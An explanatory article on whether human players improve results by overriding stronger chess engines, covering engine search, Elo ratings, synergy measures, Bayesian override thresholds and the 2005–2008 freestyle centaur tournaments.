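# Human overrides of stronger machines and what chess shows about human expertise

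## What counts as overriding a stronger machine?

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses moves by searching possible continuations and evaluating the positions it reaches. The best engines overtook the best human players in the mid-2000s, and an ordinary phone can now run one that would beat the world champion. Players study with engines every day, and some forms of the game let them consult one while they play. A player who consults an engine during a game overrides it whenever they play a move other than the one it recommends.

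Doctors, judges, recruiters and forecasters face a similar choice when a program or a formula does part of their work better than they do. The argument for leaving the machine alone is that if it is much the better judge, a person who disagrees with it is usually wrong, so overriding it adds errors. Chess is a good place to test that argument because every game has a result, strength has a numerical measure, and people have played in partnership with engines since 1998, when Garry Kasparov, then world champion, introduced the format.

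### How an engine chooses a move

In the middle of a game, White has about thirty legal moves, and Black has about thirty replies to each. That makes 900 positions after one move by each side, 810,000 after two moves each, and more than 700 million after three. No engine can follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and gives each position there a number, the evaluation, which estimates who stands better and by how much. The traditional unit is the pawn, so +1.00 means that White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn, and −3.00 means that Black's is worth about a knight.

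The program then works back up the tree, assuming that both sides play their best. Suppose White has two moves. The first is quiet and keeps White at +0.5 or better whatever Black replies. The second attacks Black's queen. If Black overlooks the attack, the evaluation is +9, but one good reply holds it to +0.2. Since Black chooses the reply, the second move scores +0.2 and the engine recommends the quiet one. Once the engine has found that good reply, it can skip Black's other replies, because none of them can raise the second move's score. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the answer. Other shortcuts can change it, such as searching less deeply after moves that look unpromising. Claude Shannon distinguished uniform search from selective search in 1950, as Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) recount in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of recent chess research.

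For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, adding up material, king safety, pawn structure and other factors with weights that they tuned. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, used a neural network trained on games it played against itself. The network estimates how good a position is and ranks the moves, so the search can focus on the most promising ones. The developers of Stockfish, the strongest engine on most lists today, kept their older kind of search and in 2020 added a small neural network for the evaluation, fast enough to evaluate a great many positions on an ordinary processor.

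Better evaluation and better selection have done more for strength than raw speed. Stefan Pohl (2026), who runs an engine rating list, measures Stockfish 19 at about 500,000 positions a second on a single processor thread of a laptop. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million a second and was far weaker. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on positions with engine annotations, and it reached grandmaster level without any search. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite this result as evidence that strong moves do not require search.

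Programmers have completely solved chess endings with seven or fewer pieces, kings included, by working backwards from the final positions. They stored the results in endgame tablebases, which show whether each position is a win, loss or draw with perfect play. An engine with access to a tablebase looks up the result instead of estimating it. In all other positions, the engine's evaluation is an estimate unless there is a forced win or draw short enough to search to the end.

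This is why a recommendation can change when the engine searches for longer. Suppose White can take a pawn with the queen. A search three moves deep finds nothing wrong with the capture, so the engine recommends it. But Black can trap the queen two moves later, and a search that reaches that far ranks the capture last instead of first. The limit of the search's depth is called the horizon. The search misses anything decisive beyond it, though a good evaluation may still pick up a hint of danger. Long endings cause a related problem. If the winning manoeuvre extends past the horizon, an engine without a tablebase may shuffle its pieces until the opponent can claim a draw under the fifty-move rule, which applies after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

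So "the engine's move" is shorthand. It means the move that a particular version recommends, on particular hardware, after a particular time.

### Elo ratings, and the gap between people and engines

Playing strength has a standard measure, the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If an opponent's rating is d points above a player's own, the player's expected score per game is

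E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a deficit of 800 points, d/400 is 2, 10² is 100, and E is 1/101, or about 0.01. The weaker player can expect one point from a hundred games. That point might be a single win or a pair of draws; the formula does not distinguish them.

| Rating deficit | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.09 |
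| 800 | 0.01 |

The 10 and the 400 are conventions. Elo chose them so that his ratings would roughly match the scale players already used, as the chess server Lichess explains. Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of expected scores by ten, so an 800-point difference gives a ratio of 100 to 1.

Magnus Carlsen tops the December 2026 rating list of the international chess federation, FIDE. His rating is 2804, twelve points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, according to the Bulgarian sports site Sportal.bg (*Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*, 2026). Pohl rates the engine Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, at 3905. In November he measured a later development version at 3914, plus or minus 8 points.

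The difference between the two numbers means very little, because ratings compare players only within one pool, as Lichess tells users who want to apply their rating from one website to another. Linking two pools requires games between their players, and the top engines and the top humans have stopped playing each other on level terms. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which runs the best known of the old engine lists, last tied its ratings to games against people in 2000. Pohl writes that engine chess has no human or "realistic" Elo numbers. He calls his own unit "Celo", for computer Elo, and fixes the scale by assigning Stockfish 19 a rating of 3905.

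An engine's rating also depends on how it is tested. Stockfish 18 is rated 3875 on Pohl's list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), an update from another group of engine testers, rates the same version 4093 at Fischer random chess, where the pieces on the back rank start in shuffled order, and 3829 at a different shuffled format. CCRL's main list for ordinary chess has Stockfish at about 3650. Pohl starts his test games from openings chosen to reduce draws, and in 27,000 games White won 9,835 times and Black 40 times. Other openings would widen or narrow the rating gaps between the same engines. Ratings also drift over time. In *Real engine ELO*, a forum discussion, Pohl and Kominek describe how engine ratings inflate, and Pohl recalls, though he is unsure of the count, that the Swedish testers twice lowered their old list by about 100 points in some twenty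 years.

Subtracting Carlsen's rating would give a gap of about 850 points using CCRL's figure and 1,100 using Pohl's. By the formula, Carlsen would then score one point in about 130 games with the first gap, or one in about 570 with the second. The 800 points in the worked example is a round number of roughly the right size, as nobody has measured the true gap.

Matches between people and chess programs clearly show that the programs are now stronger. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, the first time a computer had won a match against a reigning world champion. Matches stayed close for some years. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches with commercial programs in 2003. But in 2005 Hydra took 5½ points out of 6 from Michael Adams, the world number seven. That November Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in the last known human win against a top program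 under normal tournament conditions, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, the reigning champion, 4–2. Grandmasters have since played engines mainly in handicap games. David Smerdon, for example, beat Komodo 5–1 in 2020 with an extra knight at the start of each game. Engines have kept improving, and Stockfish gained 94 points on Pohl's list between version 16, from mid-2023, and version 19.

### What is an override, and what is not?

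An override is a person's decision to play or do something other than what the machine recommends. Because recommendations shift as the search goes on, the definition needs a fixed moment, and the natural one is when the person commits to a move. Say the engine then shows a rook move at +0.6 and a pawn advance at +0.4, and the player advances the pawn. That is an override. By the engine's own figures it costs a fifth of a pawn, and the player is betting that the figures are wrong. (Engines quite often give two moves the same evaluation. Taking the second of them is an override in name only.)

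Suppose instead that the player likes the pawn advance, makes it on the analysis board, and lets the engine search from there for ten minutes. The evaluation climbs to +0.9, and the advance becomes the engine's first choice. A player who now advances the pawn has followed the engine. The player still made a real contribution by choosing which line the engine analysed, since the engine on its own might have reached the same conclusion an hour later or never. But the engine checked the idea before the player committed to it, so a bad idea would have wasted only ten minutes.

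Choosing between two engines that disagree is a different kind of decision. The player needs some knowledge of the programs, such as which one handles blocked positions better, and can still choose wrongly. But a strong engine recommends each move, which limits the damage. The choice starts to become an override when one engine is clearly stronger and the player follows the weaker one because its move suits the player's taste.

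A person may also have a goal that the engine was never given. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament may well prefer a line at 0.00 that ends in forced repetition to a messy one at +0.7, without disputing either evaluation. This choice technically meets the definition of an override, but anyone who counts overrides to judge them should exclude such moves, because they don't test whose chess judgement is better.

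Ciancarini and Pareschi draw much the same boundary. Where the machine is far stronger, they describe human intervention in single decisions as an "asymmetric error channel", because a person has few chances to improve the choice and many to make it worse. They accept that people can still be useful in setting objectives and in selecting and orchestrating tools. The boundary matters for interpreting the evidence because a player who works with an engine usually does several of these things in one game, and we can't tell from a good result alone which of them helped.

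### Augmentation and synergy

There are two ways to score a partnership of human and machine. Let P(H) be the performance of the human alone, P(A) that of the machine alone, and P(H+A) that of the two together, all on the same measure. Ciancarini and Pareschi, who take the distinction from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, define

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

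where "max" stands for the larger of the two numbers. Augmentation is the gain over the person working alone. Synergy is the gain over whichever partner is better alone, and it can be negative.

In this example with invented figures, a club player, an engine, and the two as a team each play 100 games against the same strong opponents.

| Who plays | Points from 100 games |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 10 |
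| Engine alone | 60 |
| Human and engine, the human choosing each move | 55 |

Augmentation is 55 − 10, or 45 percentage points, and synergy is 55 − 60, or −5. The player has good reason to see the partnership as a success, but the engine would have scored more alone. By the Elo formula, a fall from 60 per cent to 55 per cent is worth about 35 rating points. Only 30 points separate Stockfish 18 from Stockfish 19 on Pohl's list, so the player's contribution has weakened the engine by roughly the difference between those two releases.

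Synergy is the right measure for overrides. A beginner who copies every engine move shows very large augmentation but zero synergy, because the beginner has contributed nothing. Augmentation also compares the result with the player alone, which is the wrong baseline here. A player considering an override would otherwise accept the engine's move, and always accepting it yields P(A). Synergy makes sense for game results, though not for every outcome. Ciancarini and Pareschi give the example of human learning. If a player trains with an engine and later plays better without it, there is no engine-alone score to compare with the improvement.

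Synergy is an imperfect measure of overrides because it also includes the effects of everything else the person did. A centaur is a team of a human and one or more engines in which the human makes the final choice. It might outscore the engine alone because the human steered the analysis well, despite several bad overrides. Measuring the value of the overrides alone would require replaying the games with the same engines, analysis and goals, but accepting the final recommendation every time.

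## Why would a weaker player's override make the result worse?

The case against overriding a stronger machine starts from reasoning alone, before anyone looks at tournament results. It has four steps.

1. Over all the positions that come up, the machine chooses better moves on average than the person.
2. An override can happen only where the two disagree.
3. Where they disagree, the machine is usually right.
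4. So overrides make the result worse on average.

In chess, the match results support step 1, and step 2 is true by definition. Step 3 looks like a further claim about chess, but most of it follows from the first two. Suppose that a club player gives up 0.02 of a point per move, on average, compared with the engine. Where the two choose the same move the player gives up nothing, so the whole loss comes from the disagreements. If they disagree about 40 per cent of moves, each disagreement costs the player 0.02 / 0.4, or 0.05 of a point on average. (Strictly, this shows that the engine's move is better on average, which is weaker than "usually right". A machine could be slightly worse in most disagreements and far better in the rest. But the conclusion needs only the average.)

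The argument's weak point is the inference from step 3 to step 4. The average covers every disagreement, and a player who overrode the engine in all of them would be playing without it. Players who consult an engine mostly follow it, and override it in a few positions where they feel sure of their own move. The conclusion holds if those positions are a fair sample of the disagreements, but it may fail if the player is good at choosing when to override. How good the player has to be depends on how much better the machine is.

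### A worked example

In an invented example, every position has a single best move, which the engine finds in 98 per cent of positions and the person in 60 per cent. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the person does no better or worse in the positions the engine gets wrong. Multiplying the probabilities then gives how often both find the best move, only the engine does, only the person does, and neither does.

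| | Engine right | Engine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 58.8% | 1.2% |
| Person wrong | 39.2% | 0.8% |

In a game of 40 moves, the engine alone is right about 16 times. The person alone is right about once every two games. (In the 0.8 per cent of positions where both are wrong, an override can only replace one inferior move with another, so the calculation leaves them out.)

Before looking at the particular position, then, the odds that the engine is right rather than the person are 39.2 to 1.2, or about 33 to 1. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the person's odds of being right by how much likelier that evidence is if the person is right than if the engine is. To make the odds even, the evidence must be about 33 times likelier if the person is right.

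A player's feeling of certainty could serve as evidence that they are right to override the engine. Suppose a player feels certain in 60 per cent of the positions where only they are right, and in 5 per cent of those where only the engine is right. This is a good instinct, since the feeling is 12 times as likely when it is justified. In 10,000 positions, the player alone is right in 120 and the engine alone in 3,920. If the player overrides whenever they feel certain, they make 72 good overrides and 196 bad ones, and the team finds the best move in 96.8 per cent of positions instead of 98. To break even, the player would have to feel certain in only about one in 54 of the positions where the engine alone is right, instead of one in 20.

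If the errors are independent, the strength of evidence needed for an override is the engine's odds of finding the best move divided by the person's. The engine's odds are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1, and the person's are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, which gives the same 33. A stronger player who finds the best move 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 to 1 and needs evidence of only about 12 to 1, so the instinct just described would roughly break even. But if the engine improves to 99.5 per cent, its odds become 199 to 1, and the original player needs evidence of 133 to 1 despite having got no worse at chess.

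The assumption of independence is convenient but probably false. Difficult positions tend to be difficult for everybody, which would make the person less reliable where the engine fails. But engines and people choose moves by different methods, and some positions that an engine's search gets wrong may be easy for a person to understand. The next table keeps the averages at 98 and 60 per cent and changes only how often the person finds the best move in positions the engine gets wrong.

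| Person's success where the engine is wrong | Person alone right | Engine alone right | Evidence needed, equal stakes | Evidence needed, gain twice the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 38.2% | 191 to 1 | 96 to 1 |
| 60% (independent) | 1.2% | 39.2% | 33 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 100% | 2.0% | 40.0% | 20 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The bottom row is the most favourable case the averages allow, because the player finds every best move that the engine misses. Even there the player needs evidence of 20 to 1. The engine is right in 98 per cent of positions and the player in 60 per cent, so the share of positions where only the engine is right is always 38 percentage points larger than the share where only the player is right. The player's share can be at most 2 per cent, which makes the engine's 40 per cent.

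### What the stakes do to the threshold

The last column of the table brings in stakes. Let q be the probability that an override is right, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it is wrong. On average the override changes the result by

qG − (1 − q)L

and this is positive only when

q > L / (G + L).

If a correct override gains as much as a wrong one loses, the player should override only when the probability of being right is above one half. If the gain is twice the loss, the threshold falls to one third, and the evidence needed in the example halves from about 33 to 16. If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold rises to two thirds, and the evidence needed doubles to about 65.

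These numbers depend heavily on the state of the game. If an override wins the game when it is right and loses it when it is wrong, and the engine's move has an expected score of s, then G is 1 − s, L is s, and the rule reduces to q > s. In a level position, where s is 0.5, the override needs a better than even chance of being right. In a winning position where s is 0.9, it needs more than a 90 per cent chance. In a bad position where s is 0.1, a player can reasonably gamble on anything above 10 per cent. If the engine's move can only draw and the player's alternative can't lose, L is zero and any chance of winning justifies the override.

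G and L also depend on who makes the moves that follow, whereas an engine's evaluation assumes good play by both sides. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) analyses the reverse of an override, in which an AI occasionally steps in while a person plays. If the AI may choose only one move, it should choose the one with the best expected result given that the person will play the rest of the game. That move can differ from Stockfish's choice, which may need an accurate follow-up that the person won't find.

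A player who overrides the engine once and then goes back to following it should judge the move by what the engine will do next. If the move begins a long plan, the engine may recommend abandoning the plan a move later, and the override will have achieved nothing. Carrying out the whole plan may require a series of overrides. If each of ten overrides has an independent 5 per cent chance of being a serious mistake, the player has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting through all ten without one. The player can reduce that risk by using the engine to check each move for tactical errors while keeping the plan.

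### Efficiency relative to an observer

Suppose that nothing a player knows or feels ever reaches the 33 to 1 mark. The engine is still wrong in one position out of fifty, but the player cannot tell which one, so they cannot benefit from its mistakes. In *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, calls such an agent "efficient" relative to the player. This means that the player cannot systematically predict its errors in the domain in question or improve on its strategy.

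The definition has two parts. Epistemic efficiency means that you cannot predict the direction in which the agent's estimates will be wrong. Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligent machine would not know the exact number, but you should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high. The machine could use any reasoning that led you to that conclusion and correct the estimate itself. Instrumental efficiency means that the agent's strategy serves its own goals at least as well as the best alternative you can think of.

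Yudkowsky's main analogy for the epistemic part is the price of heavily traded shares. These prices can be badly wrong and then correct sharply, but he argues that people can't reliably predict 10 per cent moves in the shares of the largest American companies a month ahead. Somebody who claims to have a method for it is almost certainly mistaken, even if you can't find the flaw in the method. The analogy covers only half of the idea, because a share price is an estimate and not a choice between courses of action, so he uses chess to explain the part about strategies.

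An engine produces both evaluations and moves, and a player may be able to improve on one but not the other. Suppose a player knows from experience that an engine's +1.5 usually drifts back towards zero in a certain kind of blocked position. The engine's evaluation is then not efficient relative to that player. But if all of White's moves lead to a draw, the player has no better move to suggest. The knowledge would have been useful earlier in the game, when White could still have avoided that position.

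Yudkowsky says that an ordinary person should regard a modern chess program as efficient relative to them, meaning that if it plays a surprising move, they should conclude that the move is stronger than it looks or that the one they expected was weaker. He exempts grandmasters with hours to think. He also says that chess programs are not yet so good that every apparent mistake must be a good move, so we should not dismiss out of hand the idea that a human has found something better. These claims are compatible because efficiency is relative to a particular player. A program can be efficient relative to a club player and still make mistakes that a grandmaster can identify given enough time.

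The entry is undated, but its companion, Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, uses a 2015 engine as the modern example, so both claims describe engines from before AlphaZero and before Stockfish adopted a neural network. Engines have since become much stronger, so the advice to ordinary players is safer now than when Yudkowsky gave it, and the exemption for grandmasters has probably shrunk. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* is by a player who won the North American Invitational in 1996 with a score of plus nine. When the player ran neural-network engines over those old correspondence games, in which each side had days per move, the engines found serious errors in almost all of them. This result does not tell us how often the engines themselves go wrong.

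Even for an engine this strong, efficiency relative to a given player has to be established by testing. One reader of Yudkowsky's entry offered a proof that superintelligent agents are efficient, but it does not carry over to chess engines. The proof assumes that such an agent corrects any bias it knows of and is, by definition, better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. If a person could predict an error, the agent could too, and would already have removed it. A chess engine is superhuman at choosing moves, but not necessarily at predicting when its choices are wrong. It also cannot take in a player's observation that it overrates extra material in blocked positions, though its programmers might use the observation in the next version.

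Another commenter on Arbital objects that people often assume efficiency when they have shown much less. The commenter argues that being efficient relative to humans means roughly being smarter than them in every way, while most discussions concern systems that are smarter in some ways. The commenter thinks the stronger condition makes a fundamental difference only to how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. Yudkowsky agrees that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered", but argues that we should expect it from an agent with enough cognitive power, and cites market prices and superhuman game-playing as precedents. He adds that an AI that was not efficient at chess could not play superhuman chess. This is hard to reconcile with his own statement that programs far stronger than any human still made recognisable mistakes.

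The objection matters a great deal for overrides because the exception the commenter allows is the question at issue. Whether a person can do anything useful alongside an engine does depend on whether the engine is better in every way the person could detect, and a rating gap of 800 points or more does not establish that it is.

### Better on average, or better in every position?

Yudkowsky's later story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), includes a bad version of the case for human contributions. Mr Humman, a small-town player, loses to Mr Assi, a visiting International Master, and then proposes that they form a team. He reasons that every player has different strengths and weaknesses, so each could cover for the other. Assi agrees that players' strengths and weaknesses differ, but says that one chess player can still be "just better than another", so Humman is unlikely to have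 any good advice that he could knowingly offer.

The word "knowingly" matters because a weaker player can sometimes be right when the engine is wrong. In the worked example, the person alone was right in 1.2 per cent of positions. Humman too may sometimes see a move that Assi misses, but he also sees a great many that Assi has rightly rejected, and he can't tell which are which.

The answer changes if the weaker player can recognise a type of position in which the stronger one does badly. Suppose one position in a hundred is of a certain blocked type, in which the engine finds the best move only 40 per cent of the time and the person 70 per cent, and errors are again independent. Only the person is right in 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, of these positions, and only the engine in 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. The odds favour the person by 3.5 to 1, so at equal stakes they should override whenever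 the two disagree. The overall averages can still be 98 and 60 per cent because the type is rare. Recognising the type is strong evidence for overriding, whereas merely feeling certain was not. But the player must really know the type, and have learned it from more than a few memorable games.

There is also some doubt about what "better" means for a single move. One character in the story replaces the single scale of Elo ratings with many small differences in skill, one for each position, most of them favoring the same player. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025), a blog post written in reply, quotes the passage and objects that positions have no fixed ranking of moves. Outside solved endings and forced wins, engines can disagree, and the right move may also depend on the opponent. A top player might choose an opening line that is 0.3 of a pawn worse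 by the engine's evaluation, expecting the opponent to be unprepared for it.

This shows one way a weaker player can know something useful that a stronger engine does not. An engine that assumes the best reply ignores which replies this particular opponent tends to miss. That knowledge is worth much less against an opponent who is also consulting a strong engine. The point does not rescue Humman, and apriiori grants that ratings and engine evaluations work most of the time.

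People disputed the same point about a real game in an online discussion of correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines. Someone quoted Jon Edwards, then the world champion, who had described a 38-move manoeuvre against a player named Osipov and claimed that no computer would have considered it. One commenter replied that if no superhuman program would consider a sequence, it must be inferior to those the program would consider. The same commenter thought the best policy was to remove the person and spend the money on computing power.

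Others replied that an engine can be better than humans at chess without being better at every part of it. One pointed out that an engine that cannot search thirty moves ahead cannot discover what such a manoeuvre achieves, though Edwards still needed the engine to check that no single move was a tactical blunder. Another recalled that Peter Leko had refuted a computer-prepared line during a world championship game in 2004. That example is weaker than it sounds. Kasparov had drawn two matches with commercial programs only the year before, so it was much less surprising then for a person to correct an engine.

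The repliers have the stronger logic. An engine's ranking of one sequence below another counts heavily against the lower one if the engine examined both. But an engine can also fail to consider a sequence because its purpose lies beyond the search horizon, and then it hasn't compared the two. It may then give several quiet moves nearly the same evaluation, so by its own figures, trying one of them loses almost nothing. When L is small, even a modest chance of being right can justify the attempt.

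All this shows only that useful overrides are possible. A player's own account of a clever plan can't show how common they are. One participant in the discussion proposed a better test, in which Edwards, with all his equipment, would play against an unmodified engine operated by a novice.

### The asymmetric error channel

In the worked example, overriding the engine in exactly the right positions would raise its success rate from 98 per cent to 99.2, while overriding it at every disagreement would lower the rate to 60. If the engine's success rate were 99.5 per cent, perfect overriding would add only 0.3 percentage points, but overriding at every disagreement would still lower the rate to 60 per cent.

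Ciancarini and Pareschi call this an "asymmetric error channel". They call the line between helpful and harmful contributions the "dynamic complementarity boundary" and expect it to move over time. Its position depends on the relative skill of person and machine, how they divide the work, how they interact and who has the authority to decide. A contribution that helped a weak engine may be useless or harmful to a strong one, while new ways of helping appear elsewhere.

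This interpretation has not yet been tested directly. Ciancarini and Pareschi say that intervention "can function" in this way. They developed the idea after classifying the research they surveyed, and did not go back to sort the studies by it. Only seven of the 84 groups of studies in their survey evaluate synergy between people and machines.

The asymmetry is in the opportunities to override, and a person does not have to take them all. Someone who overrides the engine in only one position out of a thousand improves the result on average if those overrides are right often enough to outweigh the losses from the wrong ones, however lopsided the opportunities are. Some centaur players believed they could do this. Shoresh (2024) notes in *Modeling the Centaur* that players in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, which let people and engines compete as teams, reported finding areas where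 they had the advantage over a superhuman program.

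## Did people playing with engines ever beat engines alone?

People working with engines won most of the big freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and in 2014 they still won more games than they lost against engines playing unattended. By 2017 they had lost that advantage. It is harder to say how much of the advantage came from overrides, because the human teams also used their own openings, several engines and sometimes faster computers.

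### From Advanced Chess to freestyle

In Kasparov's format, Advanced Chess, two players played an ordinary game, but each had a computer and could consult an engine before every move. Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first match in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each used the program Fritz 5 and had an hour per game, and the six-game match ended 3–3. Viswanathan Anand won the León events of 1999, 2000 and 2001 and lost to Kramnik in 2002. We can learn little about synergy from these matches, because both sides had an engine and no engine played alone.

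Ingo Althöfer and Timo Klaustermeyer introduced freestyle chess with a blitz tournament in August 2004. It removed the remaining restrictions, so players could work in teams and use any programs they liked. The main series was the eight PAL/CSS tournaments of 2005 to 2008. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, which also backed the Hydra chess machine, paid for them, and the German magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele ran them on ChessBase's Playchess server. Entrants played from home, usually under nicknames. Time controls ranged from 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move to 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Those who got through the qualifying stages met in knockout matches in 2005 and typically in an all-play-all final in later years. An operator could also enter an engine and let it play alone, so centaurs and engines met in the same event.

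| Event | Champion's playing name | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZackS | Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, United States |
| 2 | Zor_champ | A team in the United Arab Emirates running Hydra |
| 3 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, Hungary, author of the engine Rybka |
| 4 | Xakru | Jiří Dufek, Czech Republic |
| 5 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, Denmark |
| 6 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich |
| 7 | Ibermax | Anson Williams, England |
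| 8 | Ultima | Eros Riccio, Italy |

Powerful machines sometimes did well. Hydra won the second event with 5½ points out of 7, though it had to hold off a German centaur team in the last round, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. In the next event it tied for fifth with eleven others. In 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone came first of 112 entrants in the stage before the sixth final, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

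Still, the centaurs had better results overall. Arno Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, recalls that their lead was larger in all-play-all finals than in open tournaments. He attributes this to preparation, since players in open tournaments learned their next opponent only shortly before the game. The engines drew a great many games, particularly with White. Nickel is a correspondence grandmaster who promoted freestyle from 2005 and later directed tournaments, so he knew the events well and had a stake in them.

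### Kasparov's claim about process

The most famous result came in the final of the first PAL/CSS tournament, in June 2005. Cramton and Stephen, two ordinary club players from New Hampshire, beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600 by 2½–1½. They used three ordinary PCs. Cramton had a US rating of 1685. Stephen's was 1398 according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), or 1381 in the players' own account a few days later.

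Two Hydra machines with special chess hardware, one with 16 processors and one with 32, both missed the quarter-finals, as ChessBase reported in *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The one that played without human intervention scored 3½ out of 8, and the one whose operators could intervene scored 4. Both lost points through operator mistakes and program faults. Hydra was a strong engine, and two days after the final it began the match in which it crushed Michael Adams. Another unattended engine, Dieb Fritz, reached the later rounds, where a grandmaster with a lesser machine "completely outclassed" it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

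*AI in Chess* (2026), an online compilation, quotes the general lesson Kasparov drew from the event. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

*PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (ChessBase, 2005) gives the winners' account of how they chose their moves. For each move they picked candidates, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience of similar positions or the engines' consensus. They divided the lines between them and analysed separately. When one of them found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They also listed as strengths their knowledge of how each engine evaluated certain types of position and their ability to see past the engines' search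 horizon.

But they also gave a lot of credit to opening preparation, which mattered most in the third game of the final, the decisive one. The other three games with Dobrov were drawn. They switched to a line of the Sicilian Defence that Stephen had tried in hundreds of engine games on Playchess. On move 16 he advanced a pawn, an idea he had found in a correspondence game several months before. Opening books listed the position as fine for Black, because White usually retreated a bishop there. By then ZackS had gained two minutes on the clock, while Dobrov had used about six. Their preparation ran out on move 18, and Stephen thought that Black might already be lost for practical purposes.

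The same game contains what looks like a real override. On move 23, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. ZackS moved the queen instead, because they felt Black would have to misplace his own queen before advancing his centre pawns. They played the pawn move on the next turn. They won, but we can't tell whether the queen move was better than the pawn move, or whether White would have won anyway.

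The account supports part of Kasparov's claim. Two people with low ratings and modest hardware did beat grandmasters who also had engines, and they did it by working carefully. But "weak human" describes only their chess. They had put in hundreds of hours or games with these programs and knew how they tended to play, which made them experts at freestyle. The claim that the grandmasters had a worse process is also shaky, since the main evidence for it is that they lost, and they lost by a single game. The winners' process didn't always work either. They admitted that they had trouble in very complex positions, where they ran short of time, and that they were "probably even lost" against one earlier opponent.

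Later results make pure luck less likely. Cramton, playing under another name, qualified for the final of the eighth event in a field that ChessBase described as full of people connected with Rybka, by then the dominant engine. Anson Williams won the seventh event in 2007, then an Advanced Chess tournament in Benidorm later that year and a 30-player event in 2014. Some people were clearly better at this than others, although players could also reuse a good opening file and a fast computer from one tournament to the next.

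Nickel's own games against Hydra also suggest that a person could add something to an engine's play. In a correspondence match that lasted six months, he won both games against an older version of Hydra. He then drew a third game, which lasted five months and ended in December 2005, against the 32-processor version that had beaten Adams. Nickel has never been rated much above 2100 at ordinary chess, but he had other engines and days for each move, so he could have them analyze many lines and check the results. Three games are too few to measure an advantage, but two wins and a draw against perhaps the strongest machine of the day would be very hard to explain if he had added nothing to his engines' play.

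### Judging the games with a later engine

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used an engine to score the quality of the moves instead of counting results. His first study, in 2010, used Rybka 3. Many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so the scores may have been biased towards moves those versions had suggested. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* he repeated the work with Stockfish 4, released in August 2013. At the time of the PAL/CSS events, only Stockfish's ancestor, Glaurung, had existed.

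The data consist of 4,374 performances, each with at least 100 moves. They include all eight PAL/CSS tournaments, the León matches, computer championships, correspondence championships and games from CEGT, a group that tests engines against each other. A performance is usually one entrant's games in one event, but Regan split the long matches between engines into blocks of ten games. He used three measures.

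- Move matching is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice.
- Raw error is the average amount, in pawns, by which Stockfish thinks a move falls short of its own choice.
- Scaled error is the same average after an adjustment for how one-sided the position is, because players give up more by the raw count when they are already ahead or behind.

For both kinds of error he left out positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

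The fairest comparison is between 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines alone from 2005 to 2008. If the two groups were equally good, about half of the top performances should be freestyle. When performances are ranked by move matching, freestyle accounts for 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. When they are ranked by raw or scaled error, it accounts for not quite half. Regan attributes the difference to the CEGT engines, which did much better on error than engines in the other computer events.

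The measures can disagree because move matching ignores the size of a mistake. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on 60 per cent of moves and loses 0.20 of a pawn on each of the others, while a second matches on 55 per cent and loses 0.15. The first player matches more often, but the second has the lower average error, at 0.0675 of a pawn per move against 0.08. Average error is closer to what decides games, so the freestyle lead in matching is a weaker result than 85 out of 100 suggests.

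The CEGT engines also had more time to think. In the matches studied, each engine had two hours for its first 40 moves, or three minutes a move, while freestyle players had between 1.75 and 2.75 minutes a move over the same stretch. The extra time may account for some of the CEGT engines' low error.

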